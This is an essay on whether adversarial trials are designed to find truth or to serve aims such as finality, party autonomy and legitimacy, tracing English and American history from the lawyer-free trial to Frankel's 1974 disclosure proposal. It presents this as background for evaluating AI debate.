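# Do adversarial trials aim at truth, or at settling disputes and being accepted as fair?

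## What a trial can be for

In an adversarial trial, two opposing parties gather and present the evidence and attack each other's case, and a judge or jury that took no part in the investigation decides. This is the usual form of trial in England, the United States and other countries whose law descends from English common law. Lawyers and scholars have long disagreed about its purpose. Some hold that the contest exists to find out what happened. Others see that as one aim among several, along with settling disputes, leaving the parties in charge of them, keeping the police within the law and giving verdicts that the losing side can accept. The disagreement appears in the work of the American judge Marvin Frankel, who proposed in the 1970s that truth should come first, and of the comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška, who classified the world's procedures partly by how much control of the facts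 they leave to the parties.

The question now matters for AI debate, a proposal to train AI systems to win arguments before a judge, in the hope that honest argument will prevail. Anyone who cites trials in support of that hope needs to know whether trials are meant to find truth and whether they do, or whether they have lasted for other reasons.

### Two ways of running a trial

In an adversarial trial, the parties find and present the evidence. Each side looks for its own witnesses and documents, decides which to use, questions its witnesses in open court and cross-examines the other side's to expose errors and lies. The judge keeps order and rules on objections. American federal courts take this division of labour quite far. Under Rule 103 of the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), a party can normally complain later that the judge wrongly admitted evidence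 only if it objected in time and gave the ground. A court may correct a plain error unprompted, but a lesser mistake that neither lawyer raises will usually stand.

Inquisitorial procedure puts an official in charge of investigating the facts, which is all "inquisitorial" means here. A judge or prosecutor, depending on the country, gathers the evidence for and against the accused. At the trial, the presiding judge leads the questioning, and the lawyers add questions and arguments. France and Germany are the standard examples.

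Most real systems mix the two. Continental courts hear defence lawyers who argue as hard as any English barrister, and the American evidence code lets judges call witnesses and appoint experts themselves. The philosopher Susan Haack would like American judges to use such powers more. The legal philosopher Tuzet treats her proposal with some caution in *Arguing on Facts* (2013). He points out that a fair comparison looks at both systems at their best or both at their worst. A scrupulous investigating judge will always look better than a lawyer who hides a document, but plenty of investigating judges have been biased or malicious.

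### Four meanings of "aim"

Someone who says that trials aim at truth may mean that legislatures and courts declare truth to be the purpose of trials, or that the people in the courtroom are trying to find it. They may instead mean that the rules are suited to discovering facts, whatever the participants want, or that verdicts mostly match what happened. One of these can easily be true without another. For example, two lawyers who care only about winning could between them bring out everything that matters, while a judge sincerely devoted to truth could work under rules that hide it.

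The declared purpose of trials is the easiest to document. Under Rule 102 of the American evidence code, courts should read its provisions "to the end of ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination", though the same sentence also lists fairness and avoiding needless expense and delay. The equivalent statement for civil cases, in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, in force since 1938, omits truth and gives the purpose as "to secure the just, speedy, and inexpensive determination of every action and proceeding". Judges have been blunter about truth. In a 1945 perjury case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the function of a trial as sifting the truth "from a mass of contradictory evidence". The best-known statement comes from the Court's *Tehan, Sheriff v. United States ex rel. Shott* (1966): "The basic purpose of a trial is the determination of truth". But in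 the same paragraph the justices explained that some of the most important rules of criminal procedure have nothing to do with that purpose.

*Unsafe Verdicts* (Risinger, 2004) gives a fuller version of the official view, drawn from William Twining, a historian of evidence law. Twining read the treatises from the early nineteenth century onward and summarized what they had in common as the rationalist model. In that model, a just decision requires an accurate account of past facts, reached by reasoning from evidence, and the pursuit of truth has "a high, but not necessarily overriding, priority". Speed, low cost, humaneness, procedural fairness and public confidence also count.

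The model contains no reference to the adversary system, and many of the writers behind the model distrusted that system. The praise for it came from practising lawyers and judges. In 2004 Risinger searched a legal database and found "search for truth" nearly 3,300 times in judicial opinions since 1944, and "our adversary system" 2,410 times since 1945. Anyone who holds both ideas has to believe that a contest between two parties who value accuracy only as a tactic will still maximise it. Risinger accepts that there are arguments for this belief, at least over many cases in the long run, but he calls it an article of faith, largely independent of evidence.

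Different participants in a trial want different things. Haack, as Tuzet reports her view, contrasts inquiry, which starts with a question and looks for an answer, with advocacy, which starts with a proposition and collects the best support for it. Lawyers are advocates, but Tuzet objects that this account leaves out the judge. A judge who may punish only the person who committed the crime needs to know who that was, so truth is necessary for a just decision and is therefore one of the judge's goals, even if not the only one. That seems right about what a judge should want, but it leaves open whether a judge who hears only what two partisans choose to offer can find the truth.

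The rules of evidence serve several aims. Under Rule 403 a court may exclude relevant evidence because it would mislead the jury, which protects accuracy, or because it would waste time. Under Rule 407 an injured visitor cannot prove a landlord's negligence by showing that the landlord repaired the staircase the following week. Under Rule 408 a party cannot prove that a claim is valid by showing that the other side offered money to settle it. Such evidence might well be informative, but the usual justification for excluding it is that people would otherwise hesitate to make repairs or to negotiate.

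Results are the hardest to establish, because checking a verdict requires ground truth, an answer known independently of the trial. A trial's resemblance to science doesn't show that it succeeds, either. In *Truth, Truths, "Truth," and "Truths" in the Law* (2003), Haack describes the jury's task as a very special kind of inquiry. Jurors decide whether one side has established guilt or liability to a required degree, under policy constraints and formal rules of evidence, and they have to finish reasonably soon, whereas a historian or a chemist can leave a question open.

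### One robbery, several aims

An invented case shows how the aims differ. Luke robs a shop at knifepoint, but the police suspect his brother Daniel, who shares his flat. Officers search the flat without legal authority and find a bag holding the shop's takings and the knife. Daniel works out what Luke did and offers to plead guilty. The court accepts the plea and sends him to prison. Ten years later, a neighbouring shopkeeper finds an old camera recording that plainly shows Luke's face.

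*Accuracy* is how often findings of fact match what happened. A court concerned only with accuracy would admit the bag, because it certainly came from the robbery and the illegality of the search has no bearing on what it proves. *Rights protection* consists of limits on how the state or an opponent may obtain and use evidence, limits that courts keep even where they make findings less accurate. A court would exclude the bag on that ground. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1966, quoting its own earlier decision, that the main purpose of excluding unlawfully seized evidence is "to deter the lawless action of the police". A defendant need not be innocent to benefit. The Court also said that the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to testify against oneself, serves to preserve a system in which the state must prove its case without the defendant's help, even when the defendant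 is guilty.

Other rights help courts reach the truth. In the same opinion, the justices put the right to a lawyer and the ban on coerced confessions in this group, because violating either creates a clear danger of convicting the innocent.

The plea raises a different conflict, between accuracy and *party autonomy*, the parties' power to decide what is in dispute, what evidence to offer and whether to settle. If Daniel understands what he is doing and the prosecutor is content, no dispute remains between them, so a court that gave full weight to autonomy would accept the plea and ask little more. A court that cared about accuracy would want to know why he is so eager to plead. Judges ordinarily check that a plea is voluntary and has some basis in fact, but a bag of stolen money in Daniel's flat would probably satisfy them. Under inquisitorial procedure, an official with a duty to establish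 the facts has at least a reason to keep investigating Luke.

*Finality* is the value of a decision that ends the dispute and that courts do not reopen, even though it may be wrong. Witnesses forget and documents disappear, so a second trial may be less reliable than the first, and neither victims nor governments can plan around verdicts that never become final. These are good reasons in general, but they are weak when a recording turns up that is better evidence than anything the court had at the time, and accuracy then favours reopening the case.

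*Tehan* involved such a conflict. An Ohio jury had convicted a man in 1961 after the prosecutor dwelt at length on his failure to testify, as state law then allowed. In 1965, in another case, the U.S. Supreme Court declared such comments unconstitutional, but in *Tehan* it refused to apply the new rule to convictions that were already final. States had relied on the old rule in good faith for more than half a century, and the privilege against self-incrimination was in any case "not an adjunct to the ascertainment of truth". The refusal implies that in 1966 the justices were more willing to disturb a final judgment for a rule that guards against convicting the innocent than for one that guards privacy or dignity.

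Two further aims depend on what people think. *Perceived fairness* is how fair the participants and the public judge a procedure to be, whatever its accuracy. Daniel's plea hearing might strike everyone present as fair, although it produced a false conviction. *Legitimacy* is people's acceptance that a court is entitled to decide and that they should obey it. People can accept a court's authority even when they think its decision unfair, as the robbed shopkeeper might if he resents the exclusion of the bag but accepts the court's right to exclude it. It is less obvious which decisions would serve either aim. Some people would see the exclusion as letting a robber off on a technicality, and others as a refusal to profit from police lawbreaking. Reopening the conviction would expose an error to the public, while refusing would leave the public knowing that an innocent man is in prison. Which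 reaction prevails is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by country.

### Burden and standard of proof

In most cases no camera recorded what happened, so the fact-finder, a jury or a judge sitting alone, has to decide while still unsure. Two rules make that possible. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. In a criminal case that is the prosecution, and in a civil case it is usually the person who sues. The standard of proof determines how sure the fact-finder must be before deciding for the side that bears the burden. In common-law countries the criminal standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only that the claim be more likely true than not.

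Decision theory offers a way to express the standard as a number. Let *p* be the probability that the accused is guilty, given all the evidence. Let C_I be the cost of convicting an innocent person and C_G the cost of acquitting a guilty one, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. A conviction is mistaken with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_I. An acquittal is mistaken with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_G. Conviction has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_I is less than *p* × C_G, which rearranges to:

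*p* > C_I / (C_I + C_G)

If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 0.5. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

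The philosopher Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends a version of this formula in which a wrongful conviction counts as worse the more severe the undeserved punishment. His illustrative scale counts every three years in prison as one unit, so a thirty-year sentence for murder gives Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. The same scale would set the threshold for a crime that carries four years at only about 0.57, which is hard to reconcile with the practice of announcing one criminal standard for every offence.

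Critics of such formulas have reasonably attacked the assumption that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal are worth the same. If we keep Blackstone's ratio but convicting a guilty man also brings a benefit five times the size of the harm of wrongly acquitting him, perhaps because he would otherwise rob again, the threshold drops to 10/16, or about 0.63. Günther rules out such benefits by stipulating that a judge aims only to give wrongdoers the punishment they deserve and to spare everyone else. The threshold therefore depends on a prior view of what criminal trials are for. Some writers doubt that a number could fully describe the standard for conviction. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, suggests that a conviction more plausibly requires justified belief in guilt, and that a full account of legal proof also has to draw on political morality.

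Whatever its exact value, a threshold well above 0.5 makes verdicts less accurate. Take a hundred defendants, each of whom is guilty with probability 0.8 on the evidence. If courts convict them all, they can expect to make twenty mistakes. If they apply the 0.91 threshold, they acquit them all and can expect to make eighty. Convicting would minimise the number of errors, but criminal courts accept the larger total because all eighty are wrongful acquittals, which they regard as less grave than wrongful convictions. The example also shows that it is a mistake, though a common one, to read Blackstone as implying that a threshold of 0.91 produces ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Here it produces eighty wrongful acquittals and no wrongful convictions, and with a hundred defendants at 0.95 it would produce about five wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals.

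So "proven" cannot mean the same as "true". Tuzet disagrees, arguing that nobody could sensibly claim to have proof of something while adding that it is false. When the evidence meets the standard but the claim is false, he says, the court has only mistakenly treated it as proven. The Spanish legal theorist Jordi Ferrer takes "proven" to mean that sufficient evidence supports the claim. Tuzet's point holds for what a lawyer can consistently assert in court, but Ferrer's reading describes a verdict better, because a fact-finder who convicts at a probability of 0.95 knows that some such convictions will be false.

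The gap is wider still for an acquittal, which means only that the prosecution fell short of the threshold. The accused may be innocent or may be probably guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a model that Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built of the English case of Sally Clark, whom a jury convicted of murdering her two infant sons. The model starts with a probability of guilt of about 0.08. The incriminating evidence at the trial, bruising and the absence of any sign of disease, raises it to 0.70. At that point, a court that weighed wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally would convict. A court that followed Blackstone would acquit, even though the model rates Clark as more likely guilty than not. Evidence then emerged during the appeal that one of the boys had been ill, and the probability in the model fell below 0.005.

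## How partisan trials arose and were first defended, to 1958

For centuries, people accused of serious crimes in England faced trial without a lawyer to speak for them. The victim described what had happened, the accused answered, and the judge and jury asked questions. Lawyers took over these trials between 1696 and 1836. If England adopted the contest between lawyers because it finds truth, that reason should appear in the history of those years.

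The standard account is *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003) by the American legal historian John Langbein, who worked mainly from reports of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. He argues that the new procedure developed without a plan. Judges and politicians added lawyers to the trial to deal with particular abuses, and the lawyers then changed the trial's purpose.

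### The trial without lawyers

Under the old rule, a lawyer could not question witnesses or address the jury on behalf of anyone accused of treason or felony, the class of crimes that included murder, robbery and most theft. Larson (2023), in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America*, finds that the rule was established by the sixteenth century. A lawyer could still argue points of law, but few defendants knew enough to raise one. In a survey of more than 5,000 indictments from 1558 to 1625, objections to the legal form of the charge delayed only six trials. People charged with misdemeanours, however, could have a lawyer conduct their full defence. Seventeenth-century critics asked why the law allowed a lawyer when a small fine was at stake but refused one when the penalty was death.

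Defenders of the ban on advocates answered that it helped courts find the truth. William Hawkins, who published a leading treatise on criminal law in 1721, wrote that an honest defence takes no skill, and that an innocent person's artless manner persuades better than any hired eloquence. He added that the speech, gestures and face of the guilty "may often help to disclose the Truth", which a lawyer speaking for them would tend to hide. Lawyers began to defend advocates as an aid to accuracy only much later.

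Later writers mostly ridiculed Hawkins. Lemmings (2005), in *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England*, thinks this somewhat unfair. England had little investigative policing, so most people who came to trial had been caught in the act or with the stolen goods. Often the main question was whether they deserved to hang or to receive a milder punishment, so it made sense to watch them explain themselves. Jurors also took an active part. At a robbery trial in October 1732, a witness vouched for the honesty of the alleged victim, an apothecary. A juror contradicted the witness from the jury box, describing his own dealings with the apothecary, and the jury acquitted.

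These trials were so quick that the Old Bailey heard between twelve and twenty felony cases a day well into the eighteenth century, according to Langbein's *Understanding the Short History of Plea Bargaining*. That pace may have been adequate for trying a thief caught with the stolen goods, but it gave very little protection to a defendant whose accuser had carefully prepared a false story.

### How the lawyers came in

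Partisan trials arose first in treason cases. In the reigns of Charles II and James II, experienced lawyers prosecuted alleged plotters for the Crown, while the defendants, often held in prison until the trial, had to defend themselves alone. A passage from Langbein's book, quoted in Goodreads' *LANGBEIN Quotes*, describes the case of William Ireland, who was accused of plotting to assassinate Charles II. Ireland named witnesses who could place him in Staffordshire at the time, but told the court that his jailers had not let him send so much as "a scrap of paper" to summon them. The witnesses never came, and Ireland was executed.

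Parliament came to regard several of these convictions as miscarriages of justice. Under the Treason Trials Act 1696, people accused of treason could use lawyers to prepare their evidence, question witnesses and speak to the jury. The principle stated in the preamble was equality, meaning that the accused should be able to defend themselves in the way the state prosecuted them. A concern for accuracy lay behind this, since an alibi is worthless if nobody can fetch the witnesses. But Parliament could have met that concern by ordering officials to look for evidence on both sides. It chose instead to strengthen the defence, and only in treason cases, because politicians had particular reason to fear that charge.

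*The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century* (Langbein, 1999) dates the change in ordinary felony cases to the 1730s, when judges began to let defence lawyers examine and cross-examine witnesses. Prosecution had been growing more professional for some decades. The Treasury, the Mint, the Post Office and the Bank of England each had an officer who prepared criminal cases, and they increasingly hired barristers to present them. The government also paid rewards for convictions, which attracted thief-takers, private operators who caught suspects for money. Some, working with crooked solicitors, invented evidence and coached witnesses against innocent people. Magistrates who wanted to break up gangs promised immunity to criminals who would testify against their associates, which gave those criminals an obvious motive to accuse somebody to save themselves.

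Langbein infers that a series of scandals over such cases persuaded the judges that juries might convict on perjured evidence, and that cross-examination by a lawyer would expose some of it. Lemmings accepts the account but calls this part conjecture. If Langbein is right, the judges were worried about accuracy, but they only wanted a better test for one kind of unreliable witness. They could want that without believing that truth generally emerges from a fight between partisans.

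They also tried to keep the rest of the old trial. A defence lawyer could question witnesses but still could not address the jury, so the accused would have to answer the charge in person. According to the bookselling site IberLibro's description of Langbein's book, the lawyers defeated this plan and eventually silenced the accused. Lemmings describes a 1790 case in which William Garrow, the leading defence barrister of the day, represented a coachman accused of stealing a harness from his former employer. Garrow used his questions to suggest that the coachman had taken it in place of unpaid wages and that the employer was being vindictive. He then announced that he would call no witnesses and had advised his client to say nothing. The judge directed the jury to acquit.

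Under the procedure that Hawkins had praised, the coachman would have had to explain himself. By Garrow's time, the trial was becoming a test of whether the prosecution could prove its case. Several features of the modern trial developed as lawyers became more involved, including the prosecution's burden of proof, the right to silence and most of the rules that keep evidence from the jury. The change was slow, and even in 1800 two-thirds of Old Bailey trials involved no lawyers. Parliament completed the change with the Prisoners' Counsel Act 1836, which entitled people accused of felony to a full defence by counsel, including a speech to the jury.

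Langbein thinks the result was bad for accuracy for two reasons. The *combat effect* is the incentive a contest gives each side to hide or distort evidence in order to win. A lawyer may coach a friendly witness, keep quiet about a damaging document or make a truthful opponent look like a liar. The *wealth effect* is the advantage of the side that can pay for better lawyers and more investigation. It matters especially in criminal cases, because most defendants are poor. The two effects can also work together, since a rich party can pay for more skill at hiding evidence as well as at finding it.

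Langbein does not think the older trial was good at finding truth either. A reviewer quoted in Justinian's *Protection of the guilty* sums up his view by calling the old procedure "merely neglectful of the truth" and the new one "truth-defeating". Langbein himself writes, in an extract on Goodreads, that English and American lawyers have never satisfactorily justified "the truth-impairing tendencies" of leaving partisans to gather and present the evidence.

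Larson accepts Langbein as the authority on England, but argues that the felony trial with defence lawyers began in America. Pennsylvania formally recognised a right to defence counsel in 1701, some thirty years before the Old Bailey judges began to allow defence lawyers, and other colonies followed. Larson suggests that American members of the Inns of Court, the London societies that trained barristers, may have told English lawyers that the experiment worked, though he admits he has no direct evidence. He also finds a looser link between defence lawyers and professional prosecution than some accounts imply. Every colony that admitted defence lawyers already had public prosecutors, but some colonies with public prosecutors waited decades to admit defence lawyers, and others never did.

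If Larson is right, the thief-taking scandals cannot explain why felony defendants first got lawyers, because Pennsylvania acted before the scandals and on another continent. No direct evidence survives of why it acted, but Larson's best guess is that the colony was reacting to Parliament's decision in 1700 to try pirates without a jury, which would make the reform a defence of colonial liberties. Neither explanation involves anyone comparing the two procedures and choosing the more accurate one.

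### The advocate's duty and the value of cross-examination

The most famous statement of the advocate's role came in 1820, when the law still barred defence lawyers from addressing an Old Bailey jury. George IV wanted to be rid of his wife, Queen Caroline, so his ministers brought a bill before the House of Lords to dissolve the marriage on the ground of adultery. Her lawyer, Henry Brougham, told the Lords that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client". Brougham said the advocate had to save that client whatever the harm to himself or others, even if he threw his country into confusion.

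Lawyers have continued to cite the speech. Frankel (1975), in *The Search for Truth*, notes that a scholar had used it only months earlier to defend the conduct of President Nixon's lawyers. McKay (1981), in *In Support of the Proposed Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, adds that no code of ethics can require a lawyer to commit or encourage perjury, a limit most lawyers would accept. Within that limit, Brougham's advocate has no duty to help the court discover anything. Brougham's argument rests on what a lawyer owes to a person whom the state is trying to ruin, so it is a defence of rights and loyalty. It would be just as good if the queen were guilty, and he did not claim that single-minded loyalty would lead the Lords to the truth about her. To turn his argument into a claim about accuracy, someone would have to add that two such advocates, one on each side, inform a judge better than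 a less partisan arrangement would.

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American authority on evidence in the early twentieth century, ranked cross-examination above every other device that lawyers had invented for discovering truth in the treatise he published from 1904. A witness's first account is usually incomplete. He may leave out that he saw the robber only from behind, or that the defendant owes him money. The side that called him has no reason to ask about such things, but the opponent does. Wigmore conceded that a skilful cross-examiner could also make the truth look false, but he expected the court to deal with that through proper control.

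Even if Wigmore was right, he was praising only cross-examination, which is one part of adversarial procedure. A system could keep it and drop much of the rest, for example by having an official gather the evidence and then letting both sides question the witnesses. His claim was also a judgement from experience. To confirm it, someone would have to take cases where the truth is known and count how often cross-examination exposed a false witness and how often it discredited an honest one.

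### Pound and Frank against the contest

Roscoe Pound, then a little-known lawyer from Nebraska, told the American Bar Association that its members had turned litigation into a game. In *The Causes of Popular Dissatisfaction with the Administration of Justice*, Pound (1906) attacked what he called the sporting theory of justice, borrowing Wigmore's phrase about the instinct for giving the game fair play. He said American lawyers took it for granted that the judge was an umpire and that the parties should fight the case out in their own way. A conscientious judge therefore felt obliged to decide the contest as the lawyers presented it and "not to search independently for truth and justice".

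Pound listed the consequences. Witnesses, especially experts, became partisans. Lawyers bullied them, so people came to dread giving evidence, and courts lost information. His most specific complaint was that American appeals courts presumed that any mistake in admitting or excluding evidence had harmed the losing side, and so ordered a new trial. This gave a lawyer with a weak case a reason to provoke mistakes and save them for the appeal. Pound compared these new trials to penalties in football, where a team loses five or ten yards for breaking a rule whether or not the breach affected the play.

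Pound offered a diagnosis of civil justice only, without figures on how often treating trials as a game produced wrong results. He did not call for inquisitorial procedure. His target was an American exaggeration, since English courts, he pointed out, were just as adversarial in origin but had strongly curbed the sporting theory. Besides worrying about accuracy, he thought the spectacle gave the public a false idea of what law is for. If lawyers treat the law as a game, he argued, businesses will pay to evade it and jurors will ignore it when they dislike a party. This argument from legitimacy weakens the case for defending partisan trials on the ground that people accept them.

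Jerome Frank, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, went further in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He contrasted two theories of trials. Under the "truth" theory, a trial is an inquiry into the facts, and a court that gets the facts wrong does an injustice however well it applies the law. Under the "fight" theory, a trial is a regulated substitute for a private brawl. Lawyers liked to say that the two coincide, because the harder each side fights, the more evidence comes out. Frank agreed in part, since a party with something to lose will often find a witness whom a bored official would miss. But he thought that the fighting had gone much too far, and that the way lawyers handled witnesses proved it.

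Frank's examples are ordinary courtroom tactics. If an opposing witness is honest but timid, the cross-examiner plays on her nerves until she seems to be hiding something. If the lawyer's own witness is bad-tempered or boastful, the lawyer rehearses him before the trial so that the jury won't notice. When a witness makes a mistake that helps the client, the lawyer doesn't correct it, and he avoids any question that might reveal a fact useful to the other side. Each tactic interferes with the signs a jury uses to decide whom to believe. Frank compared the result to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

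The examples strongly suggest that adversarial procedure rewards the distortion of evidence, an effect Langbein later named. They do not show how many verdicts are wrong as a result. The opposing lawyer may repair some of the damage, for instance by asking the timid witness gentle questions after the cross-examination. How well that works depends on that lawyer's skill, and so partly on how much the client can pay.

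Frank's language spread further than his proposals, which included giving the government more responsibility for finding evidence. Risinger traces the description of trials as a "search for truth" to at least the 1840s, but finds that it became common only in the 1930s and 1940s, and he associates it with Frank more than with anyone else. Frankel later acknowledged that his own lecture followed Frank's positions in many respects. American judges now use the phrase to praise their trials, although Frank thought those trials obstructed the search.

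### Two replies in 1958

Two essays published in 1958 defended the adversarial trial more carefully, on quite different grounds. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, and John Randall, a practising lawyer, wrote the first as a report on professional responsibility for the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. They argued mainly from the psychology of the person who decides the case.

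Suppose a judge has to investigate a dispute without partisan lawyers. To know which facts matter, she needs an early idea of what the case is about. As the evidence comes in, it begins to resemble a kind of case she has seen before, so she adopts that pattern as a working guess and uses it to choose her next questions. Evidence that fits the guess now seems significant, while evidence that doesn't fit seems irrelevant, or never comes up because she hasn't asked about it. Without noticing, she has turned the guess into a conclusion. Fuller and Randall thought good intentions would not prevent this, because any investigator needs a working guess to get started. Two advocates can prevent it, because each has a motive to develop a rival account in full, and the judge can wait to decide until she has heard both.

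The robbery case described earlier shows why the argument is attractive. Police who find stolen cash and a knife in a suspect's flat see a familiar pattern. A lawyer determined to get Daniel acquitted would ask who else lived there, and would soon identify Luke as a suspect. But Daniel pleaded guilty to protect his brother. The safeguard works only when someone on each side is willing and able to press the rival account. A guilty plea removes it, and a defence lawyer without the time or money to investigate weakens it.

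This is a claim about accuracy, and it identifies the mechanism that is supposed to produce the benefit, so psychologists could test it in the laboratory, as they began to do in the 1970s. The claim supports giving the judge two well-developed accounts before she makes up her mind, but it doesn't support coaching witnesses or concealing documents, since she can hear both accounts without either practice. Frank could therefore have accepted nearly all of it and still objected to such tactics.

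Fuller and Randall made another argument that has little to do with accuracy. In explaining why a lawyer may defend a client he believes to be guilty, they said that the defence also protects society by keeping its procedure for condemning people sound. On this view, something has gone wrong when a court convicts a guilty man without a real defence, even though the verdict is factually correct. Later writers who cite the report as a theory of truth-finding leave out this argument.

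Harvard law professors Henry Hart and John McNaughton wrote the second essay, *Evidence and Inference in the Law*, for an audience that included scientists. They explained that a court works under limits that a scientist would find intolerable. It has to decide about events that nobody can repeat, when the parties ask it to, and usually on the evidence they have chosen to bring. It also can't postpone the decision. If a court declined to decide whether a driver had run a red light, it would in effect be deciding for the driver, because the injured pedestrian would receive no compensation. Courts therefore accept less than certainty and rely on the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive.

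Hart and McNaughton agreed that courts should try to get the facts right. But they saw a contested trial as society's last resort for ending a quarrel peacefully, so public confidence that courts settle disputes fairly was also at stake. This defence rests on finality and legitimacy. It explains why a court may reasonably stop short of the truth, but does not depend on partisan lawyers bringing the court closer to it.

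It isn't specific to adversarial trials either, since a French investigating judge works under much the same limits. Hart and McNaughton add a different measure of success to the dispute. Frank thinks a court that finds the wrong driver liable has failed, however smoothly the case went. Hart and McNaughton would regret the mistake, but they think the court has still done a large part of its job if both drivers accept the judgment.

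## Frankel's proposal to put truth first, 1974 to 1999

In December 1974, Marvin Frankel, who had been a federal trial judge for nine years, renewed Jerome Frank's attack on the "fight" theory in a lecture to the New York City bar association. Frank's criticism had changed little in American courtrooms. Frankel had come to think that American procedure "rates truth too low" among the aims of a trial, and he drafted a rule that would have made lawyers disclose evidence against their own clients.

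Frankel accepted the official doctrine that truth is, in principle, the paramount objective of a trial, since trials take place because people disagree about facts. But pursuing the truth is the judge's job, not the lawyer's, so a lawyer who becomes a judge has to break with years of partisan habit, and some never fully do. He described judges swapping lunchroom stories, often with pleasure, about wily advocates who had won despite the facts.

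### What the court never hears

When two sides contradict each other about whether a driver passed a red light, one of them is wrong, and a lawyer has to represent that side. Frankel therefore reckoned that advocates in court are searching for truth not much more than half the time, and then only by coincidence. In a criminal trial, the defence usually does not want the whole truth to emerge, because most defendants who reach trial did roughly what the prosecution says they did.

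The parties also control what the court can know. Paid partisans do most of the investigating, and the judge and jury wait for what those partisans choose to present. The court almost never learns what they have held back, and often doesn't suspect anything is missing. The professional code of the time forbade lawyers to break the law or take part in fraud. Beyond that, it had headings for duties to the client and to the adversary system, but none for a duty to the truth.

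Even the ban on knowingly using false evidence was weak, because lawyers could avoid learning that the evidence was false. Frankel gave the example of a lawyer who prefers not to listen to his client's recordings of important conversations, in case they contain something embarrassing, and can then present the client's story to the jury with an easy conscience. Frankel thought that lawyers quite often know their client's case is false, and much more often take care not to find out.

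Plea bargaining produced an odder case. A defendant who negotiates over a plea is normally admitting guilt. If the talks fail over the sentence, the defendant goes to trial, where the lawyer tries to win an acquittal and the jury generally may not hear of the offer.

In a footnote, Frankel warned that his factual claims were neither quantified nor tightly documented. They rested on "introspection, observation, reading, and conversations with fellow judges", and he accepted that many were debatable. The warning matters more for claims about things a judge can't observe. A trial judge can see a lawyer make an honest witness look shifty, but he can't count the cases in which a document was never produced, because by Frankel's own account the court doesn't know that the document exists. Frankel also had no independent record of the truth in the cases he had tried, so he couldn't say how many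 had ended wrongly. He granted that the skills lawyers use to discredit honest witnesses also expose liars, and he thought we would probably never learn how well the adversarial method would work if both sides were actually aiming at the truth.

### Why better judges and lawyers would not be enough

One remedy is for the judge to ask the questions the lawyers leave out. Frankel did this early in his career as a judge and still did it, but far less often, because an American judge comes to the trial without an investigative file and knows less about the case than anyone else asking questions. The judge may expose one side's secret without discovering the other's, or pursue an idea that both lawyers have already investigated and dropped. Jurors also read hints into the judge's questions, and may follow those hints or react against them.

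Frankel acknowledged that some of the best trial judges disagreed. One of them, Charles Wyzanski, had told a jury that he thought the prosecutors had charged the wrong people. The jury could not agree, and a jury under another judge later convicted the defendant. Wyzanski told the story to illustrate how much depends on who the judge is, and did not claim that he had been right.

This is an argument against active judges who know nothing about the case. Frankel saw that, and wondered whether an ignorant judge is always better than one who has a case file, as the presiding judge does in most of continental Europe.

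The other popular remedy was training. Warren Burger, the Chief Justice of the United States, wanted law schools to teach courtroom advocacy and some official body to certify trial lawyers. One skill he found lacking was knowing when not to cross-examine. Frankel objected that lawyers use this skill to keep facts out. He recalled strategy sessions about how to phrase a question so that the answer would reveal only a little. Better training would produce more lawyers who could do this well. He also thought it would do little for ethics while the rules rewarded winning.

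### The draft rule

Frankel wanted the profession to modify the adversary ideal without abandoning it, make truth the paramount objective, and give the contestants a duty to pursue it. To modify the ideal, he mainly wanted Americans to study alternatives, for example whether questioning by a well-informed judicial officer works better than cross-examination, and whether officials could record evidence early, before the parties had time to tamper with it. He called making truth paramount "a brief suggestion for a revolution" and admitted that he had no doctrine to go with it. He turned the duty to pursue truth into a draft rule of professional conduct.

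An invented case shows how the rule would work. A pedestrian sues a driver who knocked him down. The driver's lawyer has found a bus passenger who saw the car go through a red light.

- *Evidence the lawyer does not intend to offer.* The lawyer would have to tell the court and the opposing lawyer about the bus passenger. Under the ordinary rules he could keep quiet and hope that nobody else found her.
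- *Untrue statements and misleading omissions.* Suppose the driver testifies that he braked as soon as he saw the pedestrian, but leaves out that he had been reading a map. The lawyer would have to prevent the omission or, failing that, report it. The same would go for a false statement by the client or any witness.
- *Questioning.* A friend in the passenger seat says the light was green. The lawyer would have to question her with the purpose of bringing out the whole truth, including the fact that she was searching her bag at the time.

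Another clause in the draft would have treated lawyers as knowing whatever they could have found out with reasonable diligence, so they could no longer avoid the rule by refusing to listen to the client's recordings. Frankel borrowed the words about misleading omissions from a federal regulation against securities fraud. If business clients could comply with that standard, he said, lawyers could hardly call it unattainable. He also had a precedent in criminal law, a 1963 U.S. Supreme Court ruling that prosecutors must hand over important evidence favourable to the accused when the defence asks for it. His rule would have applied to all lawyers, even without a request.

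The draft also contained a large exception for anything the lawyer reasonably believed was protected by a privilege, which is a legal right to keep information from the court. The most important here is the attorney–client privilege, which covers what clients tell their lawyers in confidence. If the driver had privately admitted running the light, his lawyer would presumably not have had to report the admission. The draft would therefore have applied mainly to what lawyers learn from other people.

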